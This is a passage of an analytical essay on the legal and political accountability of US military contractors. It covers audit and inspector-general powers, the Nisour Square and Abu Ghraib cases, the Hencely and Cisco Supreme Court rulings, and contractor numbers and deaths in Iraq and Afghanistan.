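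The Pentagon also has its own contract auditor, the Defense Contract Audit Agency. It can inspect a company's plant and audit its books when the contract price depends on costs or hours worked, and it can check the cost data that companies must certify before some large awards. Its director can subpoena these records. These powers give the agency little to examine if a company sells at a fixed price and does not have to certify its costs.

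Companies that sell commercial products get lighter audit terms. The Federal Register's *Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2022) describes the standard clause, which requires them to make records available to GAO at their offices. The clause does not give the department's own auditors the same right, and it does not mention interviews. This seems sensible for office chairs, but it is less suitable for software that helps soldiers choose targets, which a company may also sell as a commercial product.

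### The $5 million rule and its exceptions

The FAR clauses do not apply to other transaction agreements, so Congress wrote a separate rule for prototypes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, an agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must let GAO examine the records of any party and of anyone else who takes part in the work. Read literally, this is broader than the rule for ordinary contracts because it does not limit GAO to records that directly pertain to the agreement, though it has no provision for interviews.

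Exceptions narrow this requirement considerably. It does not cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement allowing government audits. If a company's only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO may see only the types of records that those agreements made available. A senior contracting official can also waive the requirement in the public interest after notifying Congress and GAO and explaining why. Here too, GAO's right ends three years after the last payment.

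The first exception covers the newcomers that other transaction agreements are supposed to attract, so the $5 million rule is weakest for the suppliers the department knows least. The exception exists because a start-up may stay away if it expects government auditors to examine its accounts. GAO can still read any records the department holds. Research agreements, which fall under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, have no $5 million rule.

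Recent defence laws have not changed GAO's rights. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the statute updated on 23 September 2026, shows that the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act only corrected the spelling of two officials' titles in this section. The rule for ordinary contracts was also unchanged in the U.S. Code in August 2026. The fiscal 2025 act mainly moved approval of prototype agreements between $100 million and $500 million to a lower-ranking official.

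The fiscal 2026 act did, however, narrow what the department's own auditors can examine. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, it exempts contracts below $35 million from the government's cost accounting standards, up from $2.5 million, and doubles the threshold for full coverage to $100 million. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* adds that the act raised the $2.5 million threshold above which companies must certify their cost data, and predicts that newcomers to defence work will face fewer audits. With less certified data, the department has fewer occasions to examine companies' pricing files. An official who wants the older protections can waive the newcomers' exemptions in writing.

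Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill by mid-September 2026. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor had failed, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The House committee's draft, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, includes a review of the defence audit agencies and an amendment to the rules on other transactions.

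### What auditors found in Iraq and Afghanistan

The best test of these powers came in Iraq. In 2004 Congress created an office of special inspector general for the country's reconstruction, which Stuart Bowen led until it closed in 2013. Unlike an ordinary inspector general, Bowen could follow reconstruction money across departments, and he reported to the Secretaries of State and Defense as well as to Congress.

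The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction could readily audit and investigate companies. In 2005 its auditors examined Aegis, the firm that coordinated other private security companies, and found that it could not show that all its armed employees were qualified to use their weapons, or that it had properly vetted its Iraqi staff. The office's investigators helped convict Philip Bloom, an American businessman, and Robert Stein, the occupation authority's comptroller in Hilla, whom Bloom had bribed for contracts. By its final report, *Learning from Iraq* (2013), the office had produced 220 audits and 170 inspections, and its investigations had led to 82 convictions. Stuart Bowen, who led the office, estimated that at least $8 billion of the about $60 billion spent on reconstruction was wasted.

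In 2010 the auditors reported on a State Department contract with DynCorp, worth about $2.5 billion, to support the training of Iraqi police. They mostly criticised the department, which had at times relied on a single representative in Iraq to oversee the contract and had approved invoices without checking them properly. The auditors could see the company's bills, but only years after the department had paid them.

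Congress also set up the Commission on Wartime Contracting, a bipartisan panel of eight, to study contracting in both wars. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that between $31 billion and $60 billion had been lost to waste and fraud. The commissioners judged that, of about $206 billion in contracts and grants through the end of fiscal 2011, 10 to 20 percent had gone to waste and another 5 to 9 percent to fraud.

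These percentages were informed judgements based on hearings, audits and visits to both countries. Nobody had added up proven losses, and the estimate is hard to check because the commission's working papers went to the National Archives under a 20-year seal. The estimate also does not measure how much soldiers and civil servants would have wasted on the same projects, so it is better evidence that the government managed contracts badly than that contractors waste more.

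The commission asked Congress for a permanent special inspector general for overseas operations. Congress chose a cheaper arrangement. Since 2013, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency have shared the work, with one taking the lead on each operation.

A more basic problem outlasted both offices. In July 2021 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify its private security contractors or their contracts, because its offices recorded them inconsistently. An inspector general can subpoena any of these companies, but only after identifying them. The report came 14 years after guards from the contractor Blackwater killed Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square, which prompted new rules. GAO also found that no single senior official was responsible for checking whether the department followed those rules.

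### Agreements that the Pentagon cannot trace

The same problem arises with other transaction agreements, which involve much more money. GAO's September 2025 review, which charted their tenfold growth, tried to find out what the department had got in return. It sampled 18 weapon programmes: eight in Army air and missile defence, four in long-range Army weapons and six in space. GAO chose areas that used these agreements heavily and warned that the sample does not represent other programmes. Ten of the 18 planned to move to standard contracts, two to stay on prototype agreements throughout, and two to go into production without a new competition. The other four had no settled path, and the Army had already cancelled one of them, a long-range howitzer whose gun tube could not withstand repeated firing.

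The department could not say how many prototypes had led to standard production contracts. It had told Congress of 48 such contracts for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven qualified and that most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form they sent to their offices. They had also discussed changing the procurement database to track these contracts automatically but decided it was not a priority.

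GAO found a similar problem with work that went through consortium managers. Of 2,431 database records from fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 listed the manager as the company doing the work. Part of the cause is the software, which copies details from the original agreement into every later change, so an official who adds a project cannot enter the name of the company doing the work. The department also does not know how much of the $59 billion it committed to agreements involving newcomers reached them.

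The problem is poor record-keeping more than a lack of legal access. The missing names are mostly in the files of the officials who manage the agreements, and GAO has a right to see those files. But GAO has to collect the names office by office, and a committee that wants to know which companies the Pentagon depends on cannot simply look them up. GAO recommended tracking the production contracts and reporting consortium members accurately, and it lists both recommendations as open. A December 2024 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave the Pentagon a year to start tracking awards to small businesses and newcomers.

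### Intelligence programmes

Secrecy limits auditors far more than contracting does. GAO may not sue an agency or subpoena a company for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence also generally bars agencies from opening core work, such as collection and analysis, to GAO. These limits apply whether a government analyst or a contractor wrote the records. GAO can still study how the agencies are managed, including how they count their contract staff.

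Inspectors general can get closer to contractors, and in one respect those at the intelligence agencies have stronger powers than those in civilian departments. The law that created the CIA's inspector general gives the office access to employees of CIA contractors as well as CIA staff. People who refuse to cooperate may lose their jobs, and companies that refuse may lose their contracts. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community has similar powers. The CIA's director can halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees.

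These inspectors general report mainly to officials and committees who cannot share much of what they learn. A contract analyst at the CIA may therefore face closer questioning than a contract engineer at a civilian department, while the public learns less about it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

All of this assumes that somebody independent holds the office. On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed a large group of inspectors general in brief emails that cited changing priorities. They included the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which together oversee most of the contractors discussed so far. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, but the president had given neither.

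Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could lawfully remove them again after giving the proper notice. The ruling leaves the notice requirement in force but makes it a weak protection, since a president who ignores it may face no practical consequences.

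After the inspectors general were dismissed, career auditors kept working under acting heads, and their subpoenas were as valid as before. But an acting head whom the president can replace at any time has some reason to avoid an audit that would embarrass the secretary. The dismissals therefore weakened oversight of both officials and contractors, but did not necessarily widen the accountability gap between them.

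### Do contractors escape inspectors general?

Suppose the Pentagon's inspector general investigates the checkpoint shooting. The office can subpoena the company's log without waiting for the department to collect it. If an engineer who tuned the software refuses an interview, the office can use its rarer power to summon the engineer, but it must notify the Attorney General. If the Army had written the software, investigators would have had the log directly, and a commander could have ordered the engineer to answer. Outsourcing slows the investigators somewhat, but they can get the same evidence.

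GAO might have less access. If the agreement is worth $4 million, or the company is new to government work, GAO may have no right to see the log unless the officials who drafted the agreement included that right. At a civilian department, even the inspector general could not compel the engineer to answer questions.

Inspectors general can therefore reach contractors, but outside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies they usually cannot compel a contractor's employees to testify, whereas a department can order its own employees to answer. More auditors would not fix that, but Congress could by giving every inspector general the power to subpoena witnesses. An early version of a 2016 reform included that power, but Congress dropped it. The Justice Department had worried that compelled interviews could interfere with criminal cases. The Pentagon's inspector general must give the Attorney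 General seven days' notice, which seems a fair answer to that worry.

Contracting in Iraq also supports a separate complaint that inspectors general often reach contractors too late. The delays had much more to do with how few officials oversaw the work and how poorly departments recorded who was doing it than with inspectors general lacking the power to subpoena witnesses. For example, the State Department had only one representative in Iraq to check DynCorp's invoices.

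## Whether courts can hold war-zone contractors liable

Inspectors general can establish what a contractor did, but unlike courts, they cannot imprison anyone or make a company compensate the people it hurt. However, the law on unlawful violence abroad is very different for soldiers, the US government and contractors.

Soldiers are subject to military law anywhere in the world. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and the longest sentence, ten years, went to Charles Graner, a reservist. Compensation is harder for victims to get. A suit over something a soldier did on duty generally becomes a suit against the United States, which has kept its immunity from claims arising from wartime combat or injuries in a foreign country. American commanders sometimes make condolence payments to families, but no one can sue for such a payment.

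A contractor's position is close to the reverse. Courts-martial of contractors are rare, and civilian prosecutors need a criminal statute that applies abroad. Local courts may not help either. In Iraq, an order from the US-led occupation authority shielded contractors from Iraqi prosecution for acts under their contracts, and the US military's contractors kept that protection until the start of 2009. But a private company does not automatically share the government's immunity, so its victims at least have someone to sue. (Suits over false billing follow separate rules, because the government is the victim there.)

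### The Nisour Square prosecutions

On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards who protected American diplomats drove a convoy into Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad traffic circle, and began shooting. Iraqi authorities counted 17 dead, and FBI investigators concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. The guards said they believed they were under attack.

Prosecutors have charged contractors under the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000. The Act covers people working for or accompanying the armed forces abroad who commit a crime there that would carry more than a year in prison on federal territory at home. Trials take place before an ordinary federal jury. At first the Act reached only the Department of Defense's civilian employees and contractors. Congress extended it to other agencies' staff and contractors in 2004, after Abu Ghraib, where civilian interrogators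 worked under a Department of the Interior contract. The extension covers them only to the extent that their jobs relate to supporting the Department of Defense's mission overseas.

The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets American courts try contractors for serious crimes committed abroad, but it covers those working for agencies other than the Defense Department only if their work supports that department's mission. The Blackwater guards prosecuted for the 2007 Nisour Square shooting in Baghdad worked for the State Department. Their lawyers argued that protecting diplomats was the State Department's own mission, so the Act did not cover them. Prosecutors replied that soldiers would otherwise have had to do the guards' work. The D.C. Circuit sided with the prosecutors in 2017. That reasoning fits Iraq, where diplomats and troops were working on the same reconstruction, but it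 would be much harder to apply to a guard at an embassy in a country with no American military operation. Bills to remove the requirement came before Congress several times in the 2010s, but none passed.

The Act sets the same condition for civil servants, so this weakness does not come from outsourcing. If the State Department's own security officers had fired the shots, their lawyers could have made the same objection. Military law always covers soldiers, so the weakness affects only civilians, whether they are contractors or government employees.

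Problems with evidence delayed the case more than disputes over jurisdiction did. FBI agents reached the square weeks after the shooting. By then the guards had given statements to State Department investigators, who warned them they could lose their jobs if they refused and promised not to use their answers in a criminal case. In December 2009 a federal judge, Ricardo Urbina, dismissed the charges because prosecutors had relied on those statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and prosecutors later brought roughly thirty Iraqi witnesses to Washington to testify.

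In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter. The appeals court then ordered a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the other three, whose 30-year terms it found grossly disproportionate. Slatten's second trial ended in a hung jury, and his third in another murder conviction and a life sentence. The others received between 12 and 15 years. On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four.

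Trump's pardons undid the most important criminal convictions of American security contractors from the Iraq war, but they are poor evidence of an accountability gap because presidents can pardon soldiers too. A year earlier, he had pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant whom a court-martial had convicted of murder over the shooting of Afghan civilians.

Prosecutors have had other options, including a 2001 law that extended federal criminal jurisdiction to American bases and missions abroad. They used it to convict David Passaro, the contractor who abused an Afghan detainee. In 2006 Congress also extended military law to civilians who accompany the armed forces in the field during operations short of declared war. Two years later the Army court-martialled Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter with Iraqi and Canadian citizenship, for stabbing a colleague. The highest military court upheld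 his conviction in 2012, partly because, as a foreigner abroad, he could not claim an American's constitutional rights. An American contractor would have a stronger objection to a court-martial, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the military could not try soldiers' civilian wives for murder.

### Al Shimari v. CACI

No prosecutor charged CACI's interrogators over Abu Ghraib, so in 2008 a group of former detainees sued the company in Virginia, where it is based. Three of them reached a verdict: Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal, Asa'ad Zuba'e, a fruit vendor, and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) describes the abuse of detainees at the prison between October and December 2003, which included sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks by dogs and long periods in painful positions.

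The suit began with 20 claims, some under state law and others under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs that violate international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had left room for a few modern claims under the statute, provided they rested on rules as widely accepted and precisely defined as the eighteenth-century bans on piracy and mistreating ambassadors.

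Only two claims remained at trial: conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the soldiers who tortured them, and that the company was responsible for its interrogators. They did not have to prove that a CACI employee had personally tortured them.

The case against CACI took 16 years to reach a jury. CACI repeatedly asked the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, to end the case before trial. The full court dismissed one appeal in 2012 because it came too early. On the same reasoning, a panel of the court dismissed another, in which CACI claimed to share the government's immunity (Floyd, 2019). The Supreme Court also narrowed the Alien Tort Statute in 2013 and 2021, and each time the plaintiffs had to show again that American courts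 could hear a case about a prison in Iraq.

The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a unanimous verdict, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs. In November 2024, a second jury awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total.

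On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. CACI had relied on defences that almost any war-zone contractor would raise. According to Just Security, the judges rejected its claim to share the government's immunity because CACI had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts in question. CACI also argued that courts should not review military decisions. The judges replied that a court can decide whether military conduct was lawful, even if it may be unable to decide whether it was reasonable.

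The judges also rejected CACI's complaint about state secrets. They found that secrecy had not stopped the company from disputing whether the abuse happened or whether its employees were involved. The trial took place without revealing any secrets, which is evidence against the claim that secrecy makes such trials impossible.

The United States kept its own immunity, so CACI could not make the government repay the damages. In a later brief, CACI (2026) objected that the plaintiffs had never sued the soldiers who abused them or used the lawsuit to identify those soldiers. Suing the soldiers would probably have gained the plaintiffs little, because the United States could have tried to take the soldiers' place and claim immunity. CACI was the only defendant that had money and lacked sovereign immunity of its own.

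### How Cisco v. Doe undid the verdict

The verdict stood for five months after the Fourth Circuit upheld it. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case about a different kind of contractor, the technology company Cisco. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed, had sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding and abetting torture and other abuses, alleging that it built surveillance tools that helped Chinese officials find and detain them.

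In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned mainly that such cases almost always touch on foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president, and that only Congress should create new rights to sue. Congress had also already passed the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets some victims sue their torturers. The decision did not affect claims over the three offences the English jurist William Blackstone listed in 1769: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

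Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) adds that the House committee behind the 1991 Act wanted the Alien Tort Statute to stay intact, which is a strong objection to treating the Act as a substitute for it.

The majority's reasons also fit CACI less well than Cisco. Cisco's accusers would have had to prove that Chinese officials broke international law, which could have strained relations with Beijing. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs accused no foreign government, and in March the Fourth Circuit had thought that refusing to hear them posed the greater risk to foreign relations. But the Supreme Court's rule has no exception for cases where the reasons for it are weak. The 1991 Act does not help the plaintiffs either, because it covers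 individuals who torture under the authority of a foreign nation, and CACI is an American company that was working for the United States.

The plaintiffs argued that their claims could still proceed because they corresponded to piracy. They said CACI had pursued profit through acts of cruelty, without any government's authority and in a place that no foreign government controlled. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that the Fourth Circuit had called the defendants modern-day pirates in March. CACI replied that being like pirates did not make the defendants pirates.

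On 28 August 2026, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated*, the Fourth Circuit agreed with CACI. It took only a few paragraphs to reverse the verdict and order the case dismissed. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery on the high seas and that the plaintiffs had never alleged it. The court also withdrew its March opinion, so the rulings against CACI's other defences are no longer binding.

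The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could in principle sue again on other grounds, but time limits would probably bar most claims about events in 2003. On 30 November they asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). Their lawyers say that *Cisco* still allows such cases. The petition is unlikely to succeed, since the six justices in the *Cisco* majority had ruled out new claims only five months earlier.

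No other suit by Abu Ghraib detainees reached trial. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* mentions two earlier suits, one dismissed in 2009 and the other settled in 2012. In the dismissed case, *Saleh v. Titan*, the D.C. Circuit ruled that federal law blocked state-law claims against contractors working under military command in combat. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in April 2026, two months before *Cisco*, but too late to help the Abu Ghraib detainees.

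### From Boyle to Hencely

The rule in *Saleh* grew out of a much narrower defence for companies that build what the government orders. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) arose after a Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward, so the company could not have satisfied both the contract and the state safety rule the father proposed.

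The Supreme Court held that state law must give way in suits over the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The justices reasoned that the government is immune from suit over its choice of a helicopter design, and that suits against the manufacturer over the same choice would still cost the government money because companies would raise their prices.

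*Boyle* still allows many suits. When the government buys a standard model, it has usually made no design choice to protect. The Court also gave the example of a contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. A state could still require the maker to include a safety feature, because the maker could comply with both the state's rule and the contract.

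Lower courts later extended the idea to services in war zones. The Fourth Circuit followed *Saleh* and held that federal law blocked any injury claim against a contractor that the military had integrated into combat activities under its command. The contractor did not have to show that it had followed orders, so the rule also protected companies that disobeyed them.

Winston Hencely, a former Army specialist, challenged this rule after a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. On Veterans Day 2016 he confronted Ahmad Nayeb, who was walking towards the site of a five-kilometre race. Nayeb detonated his vest, killing five people and leaving Hencely, who was 20, permanently disabled. Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked in the base's vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, a large American company. The military knew about his past with the Taliban but had cleared him to work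 there under its "Afghan First" policy, which pressed contractors to hire local people.

Fluor was supposed to escort Nayeb everywhere on the base except his work site. According to the Army's investigation, it relied instead on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee, and it took nearly an hour for anyone to notice Nayeb was missing. He had borrowed tools he didn't need for his job and used them to make the bomb. The Army called Fluor's complacency and poor supervision the main contributing factor. Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled for Fluor without deciding whether it had been negligent.

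On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue in the suit. The military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. A state rule against careless supervision could hardly conflict with an Army contract that required careful supervision. The majority compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract used as an example in *Boyle*.

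The majority also rejected the argument that the Constitution's war powers bar these suits even without a statute. In 1804 the Court had ordered a Navy captain to pay damages for seizing a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed. In the 1850s it had upheld a judgment against a colonel who seized a merchant's goods during the Mexican-American War. And in 2008 the Department of Defense had told contractors not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from liability for their own acts.

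### The argument from the war powers

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and expressly denies them to the states. They concluded that state injury law cannot apply where it would substantially interfere with how the military fights. In their view, it doesn't matter that Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law, because states may not regulate security on a base under attack.

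Alito expected the trial to intrude on military decisions. Fluor has said it will blame the military for giving a former Taliban member access to the base. A jury might then have to judge the Afghan First policy, which accepted some danger to build up Afghanistan's economy and win over former insurgents. Fluor could demand sensitive documents and question commanders about their decisions. The government's immunity would keep it out of the case, and Fluor might have to pay all the compensation even if the military shared the blame. Alito also warned that contractors might start weighing commanders' instructions against what a jury might decide years later, and that the court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016.

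The dissent's concerns are serious, but their weight varies from case to case. The Fourth Circuit had concluded that Hencely's claims would not require judging whether military decisions were reasonable. The lawsuit concerns missing escorts and borrowed tools, and the Army had already investigated both and published its criticism of Fluor. The concerns would carry more weight in a suit over a contractor's choice of targets under loose instructions, where the contractor's judgement and the commander's would be hard to separate. A judge can dismiss such claims or keep secrets out of evidence without barring suits over plain disobedience.

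Alito thought federal injury law could still apply to contractors in war zones, but he left open what claims it might offer. Two months later, all three dissenters joined the majority in *Cisco*, which stopped federal courts from creating such claims under the Alien Tort Statute. If the dissent had prevailed in April, someone injured in a war zone by a contractor that disobeyed the military might have had no claim until Congress created one.

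### When the contractor followed orders

A contractor that departs from its instructions can now be easier to sue than the government that hired it, but one that follows them is much better protected. In *Yearsley* (1940), landowners sued a company whose dikes on the Missouri River had washed away part of their land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because it had built the dikes as the government asked. The victims of a wrong that the government ordered may therefore have nobody to sue, since the government is immune and the contractor can use its orders as a defense.

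*Yearsley* protects contractors only if the government had valid authority to give the order. The Navy captain of 1804 had to pay damages because his orders were unlawful, and a company could hardly defend itself by citing an order to torture. But much harm in war comes from orders that are lawful and badly judged, such as a rule to fire on cars that come too close to a convoy. The Court also did not settle whether *Boyle* extends to combat services at all, so contractors and victims will keep arguing over which decisions count as the military's own.

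This immunity for contractors who follow military orders is not in itself an accountability gap, because people whom soldiers hurt under the same orders could not win damages either. But it gives companies a reason to get detailed instructions in writing, and it makes a victim's case depend on knowing instructions that may be classified. Both Hencely and the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs relied heavily on the military's own investigations. Someone whose injury the Army never investigated, or whose report it kept secret, would find it far harder to prove that a contractor had disobeyed.

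The family of a driver killed at the checkpoint in the earlier example would face all of these obstacles. If the Army had set the precise threshold at which the software flagged a car, the company could invoke *Boyle*, provided it had disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defence would be much weaker if the Army had bought a standard product and left the threshold to the company. If the company had skipped a test its contract required, *Hencely* would help the family, although a court might apply the law of the country where the shooting happened. In any of these cases, the family would need the company's log, which a court could order the company to produce unless the government claimed the log was a state secret. If the Army had written the software itself, the family would have no company to sue.

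## Who takes political responsibility for contractors in Iraq

The Nisour Square trials determined which guards had committed crimes. Whether the State Department should have relied on hired guards in Baghdad, and whether voters should blame a president who sent too few soldiers to do the job, are questions of political responsibility, which the trials did not address. An elected or appointed official is politically responsible for a decision if the public and the legislature can see it, trace it to that official and penalize the official for it, for example through lost votes, a forced resignation or a smaller budget.

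Legal liability generally requires that someone broke a rule, but political responsibility does not. For example, a president can lose an election over a lawful war that goes badly. It is also possible for a guard to go to prison while every official who approved the guard's contract stays in office.

Critics of military contracting argue that it hides a war's toll and who chose to fight it. Limits on troop numbers usually don't apply to contractors, the official death toll leaves them out, Congress hears less about their contracts than about troop deployments, and officials can blame the companies. There is good evidence that official figures omit contractors and their deaths, but much weaker evidence that officials succeed in shifting blame onto companies.

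### Contractor numbers and troop ceilings

For most of the war's first four years, the US government did not know how many contractors it had in Iraq. In December 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a panel reviewing the war for Congress, put the number at 5,000. That same month, according to the Cato Institute, the military's Central Command put it at about 100,000, not counting subcontractors.

Regular official counts began in the second half of 2007. Peters (2021), in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*, compiled them for Congress alongside troop numbers:

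| Period | US troops in Iraq | Department of Defense contractors in Iraq | Security contractors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2007 | 165,607 | 154,825 | No figure |
| July–September 2008 | 146,900 | 163,446 | 10,446 |
| April–June 2009 | 134,500 | 119,706 | 15,279 |
| July–September 2010 | 48,410 | 74,106 | 11,628 |
| July–September 2011 | 44,755 | 52,637 | 9,554 |

These figures leave out contractors who worked for other departments, including the Blackwater guards at Nisour Square. In August 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that there were about 190,000 contractors in total, including those outside the Department of Defense.

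Contractors left Iraq more slowly than the troops did. Between the summers of 2008 and 2010, troop numbers fell by two-thirds and contractor numbers by 55 percent. By the summer of 2011, troop numbers were 70 percent lower than three years earlier, but the number of security contractors was only about 9 percent lower. Hired guards probably took over some work that soldiers had been doing. The remaining people and bases still needed protection, so this doesn't prove that anyone kept the guards there to make the withdrawal look bigger.

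Contractors may also have spared the administration some bargaining with allies. The political scientist Peter Singer pointed out in *Warriors for Hire in Iraq* (Brookings, 2004) that Iraq had more contractors than troops from any one ally, including Britain. Global Risks alone reportedly had 1,100 employees there, mostly from Nepal and Fiji, which would have made the company the sixth-largest contributor of troops.

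A troop ceiling limits how many military personnel may be in a country at one time. When American forces returned to Iraq to fight the Islamic State, the ceiling rose from 3,100 at the end of 2014 to 5,262 in 2017. Over the same period, the number of Department of Defense contractors, who did not count toward the ceiling, grew from an estimated 250 to 4,609. Officials may have used contractors to get around the ceiling, but these figures don't show that they did, because both numbers would have risen anyway as the campaign expanded.

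The most direct testimony comes from Afghanistan, where the American commander, General John Nicholson, told a Senate committee in February 2017 that the military had to "substitute contractors for soldiers" to stay under its troop ceiling. Peters notes that the ratio of contractors to troops clearly rose between 2012 and 2017, but that it is hard to tell whether this supports Nicholson's claim. A withdrawal can raise the ratio without any substitution if troops leave before contractors.

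Troop ceilings can miss soldiers too. In August 2017 the Pentagon began counting troops in Afghanistan who were on short missions or temporary duty, which raised the reported total from 8,300 to 11,100. Later that year the Pentagon stopped publishing troop numbers for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, saying adversaries could exploit them. It kept publishing contractor numbers, so for the next three years the public had better official figures for contractors than for soldiers.

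Congress has done little about the substitution of contractors for troops. In 2017 the House passed a provision to discourage it in Afghanistan, but negotiators on the final defence bill settled for a briefing from the Secretary of Defense. Congress had been stricter in Colombia in 2001, when it capped the numbers of both military advisers and contractors in an American aid programme. According to The American Interest's *The Mercenary Debate* (2009), companies got around that cap by hiring people from third countries.

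### Deaths outside the official toll

The Pentagon publishes the name of each service member who dies in a war, but it does not include contractors in the official toll. Most public information about their deaths comes from insurance claims filed with the Department of Labor under the Defense Base Act, which requires companies working for the US government abroad to insure their employees.

The procurement lawyer Steven Schooner and his co-author Collin Swan used these claims to calculate what share of American-side deaths the official toll left out. Their figures for Iraq and Afghanistan, quoted by the law firm Naylor Law, show that contractors accounted for 4 percent of deaths in 2003, 27 percent from 2004 to 2007, and 40 percent from 2008 to 2010, including 47 percent in 2010 alone. Counting contractors would therefore have raised the toll by more than a third from 2004 to 2007 and by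 nearly 90 percent in 2010.

The claims probably understate contractor deaths because they include only reported cases. But the comparison also mixes nationalities, since most contractors were Iraqis or other foreigners, while the military toll covers only American forces and leaves out, for example, the Iraqi soldiers who died fighting beside them. Contractors' share of deaths also rose partly because military deaths in Iraq fell, and the rise does not show that each contractor died in a soldier's place.

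Schooner and Swan (2012) explain in *Dead Contractors* that the omission matters politically because public support for a war tends to fall as military deaths rise, an effect researchers call casualty sensitivity. If voters judge a war partly by its death toll, they will judge it too favorably when contractor deaths are left out. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the research Schooner and Swan cite finds that support falls at very different rates in different wars, and some people respond to losses by wanting to escalate.

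This can happen without officials intending it. Schooner told reporters, in an article republished by Truthout as *This Year Contractor Deaths Exceed Military Ones in Iraq and Afghanistan*, that he was not accusing the Bush or Obama administrations of deliberate deception, but he objected to presidents welcoming a fall in military deaths without mentioning contractors. Officials also had a practical reason to hire guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq* describes a shortage of troops and State Department security agents.

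### Whether Americans care less about contractors

Contractor deaths might cost a president less support because voters do not know about them, or because voters know and do not mind as much. The legal scholar Jon Michaels, whom Schooner and Swan quote, suggests both, writing that contractors enter neither into the official body counts "nor, it appears, into our hearts." Publishing more information would help only if people care about what they learn.

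The political scientists Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman tested both explanations in work that led to *Private Security and Democracy* (2010). They first looked at how visible contractors were. Avant reported in *The American Interest* that, from the start of the war through early 2007, the *New York Times* published 47 articles mentioning American soldiers or troops for every one mentioning private security companies, contractors or mercenaries, although there were about as many contractors as troops in Iraq at the time.

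The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect of contractors, because almost any article about the war mentions troops in passing. But the period included the two biggest contractor stories before Nisour Square, the killing and mutilation of four Blackwater employees in Fallujah and the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Without them, contractors would have received an even smaller share of the coverage.

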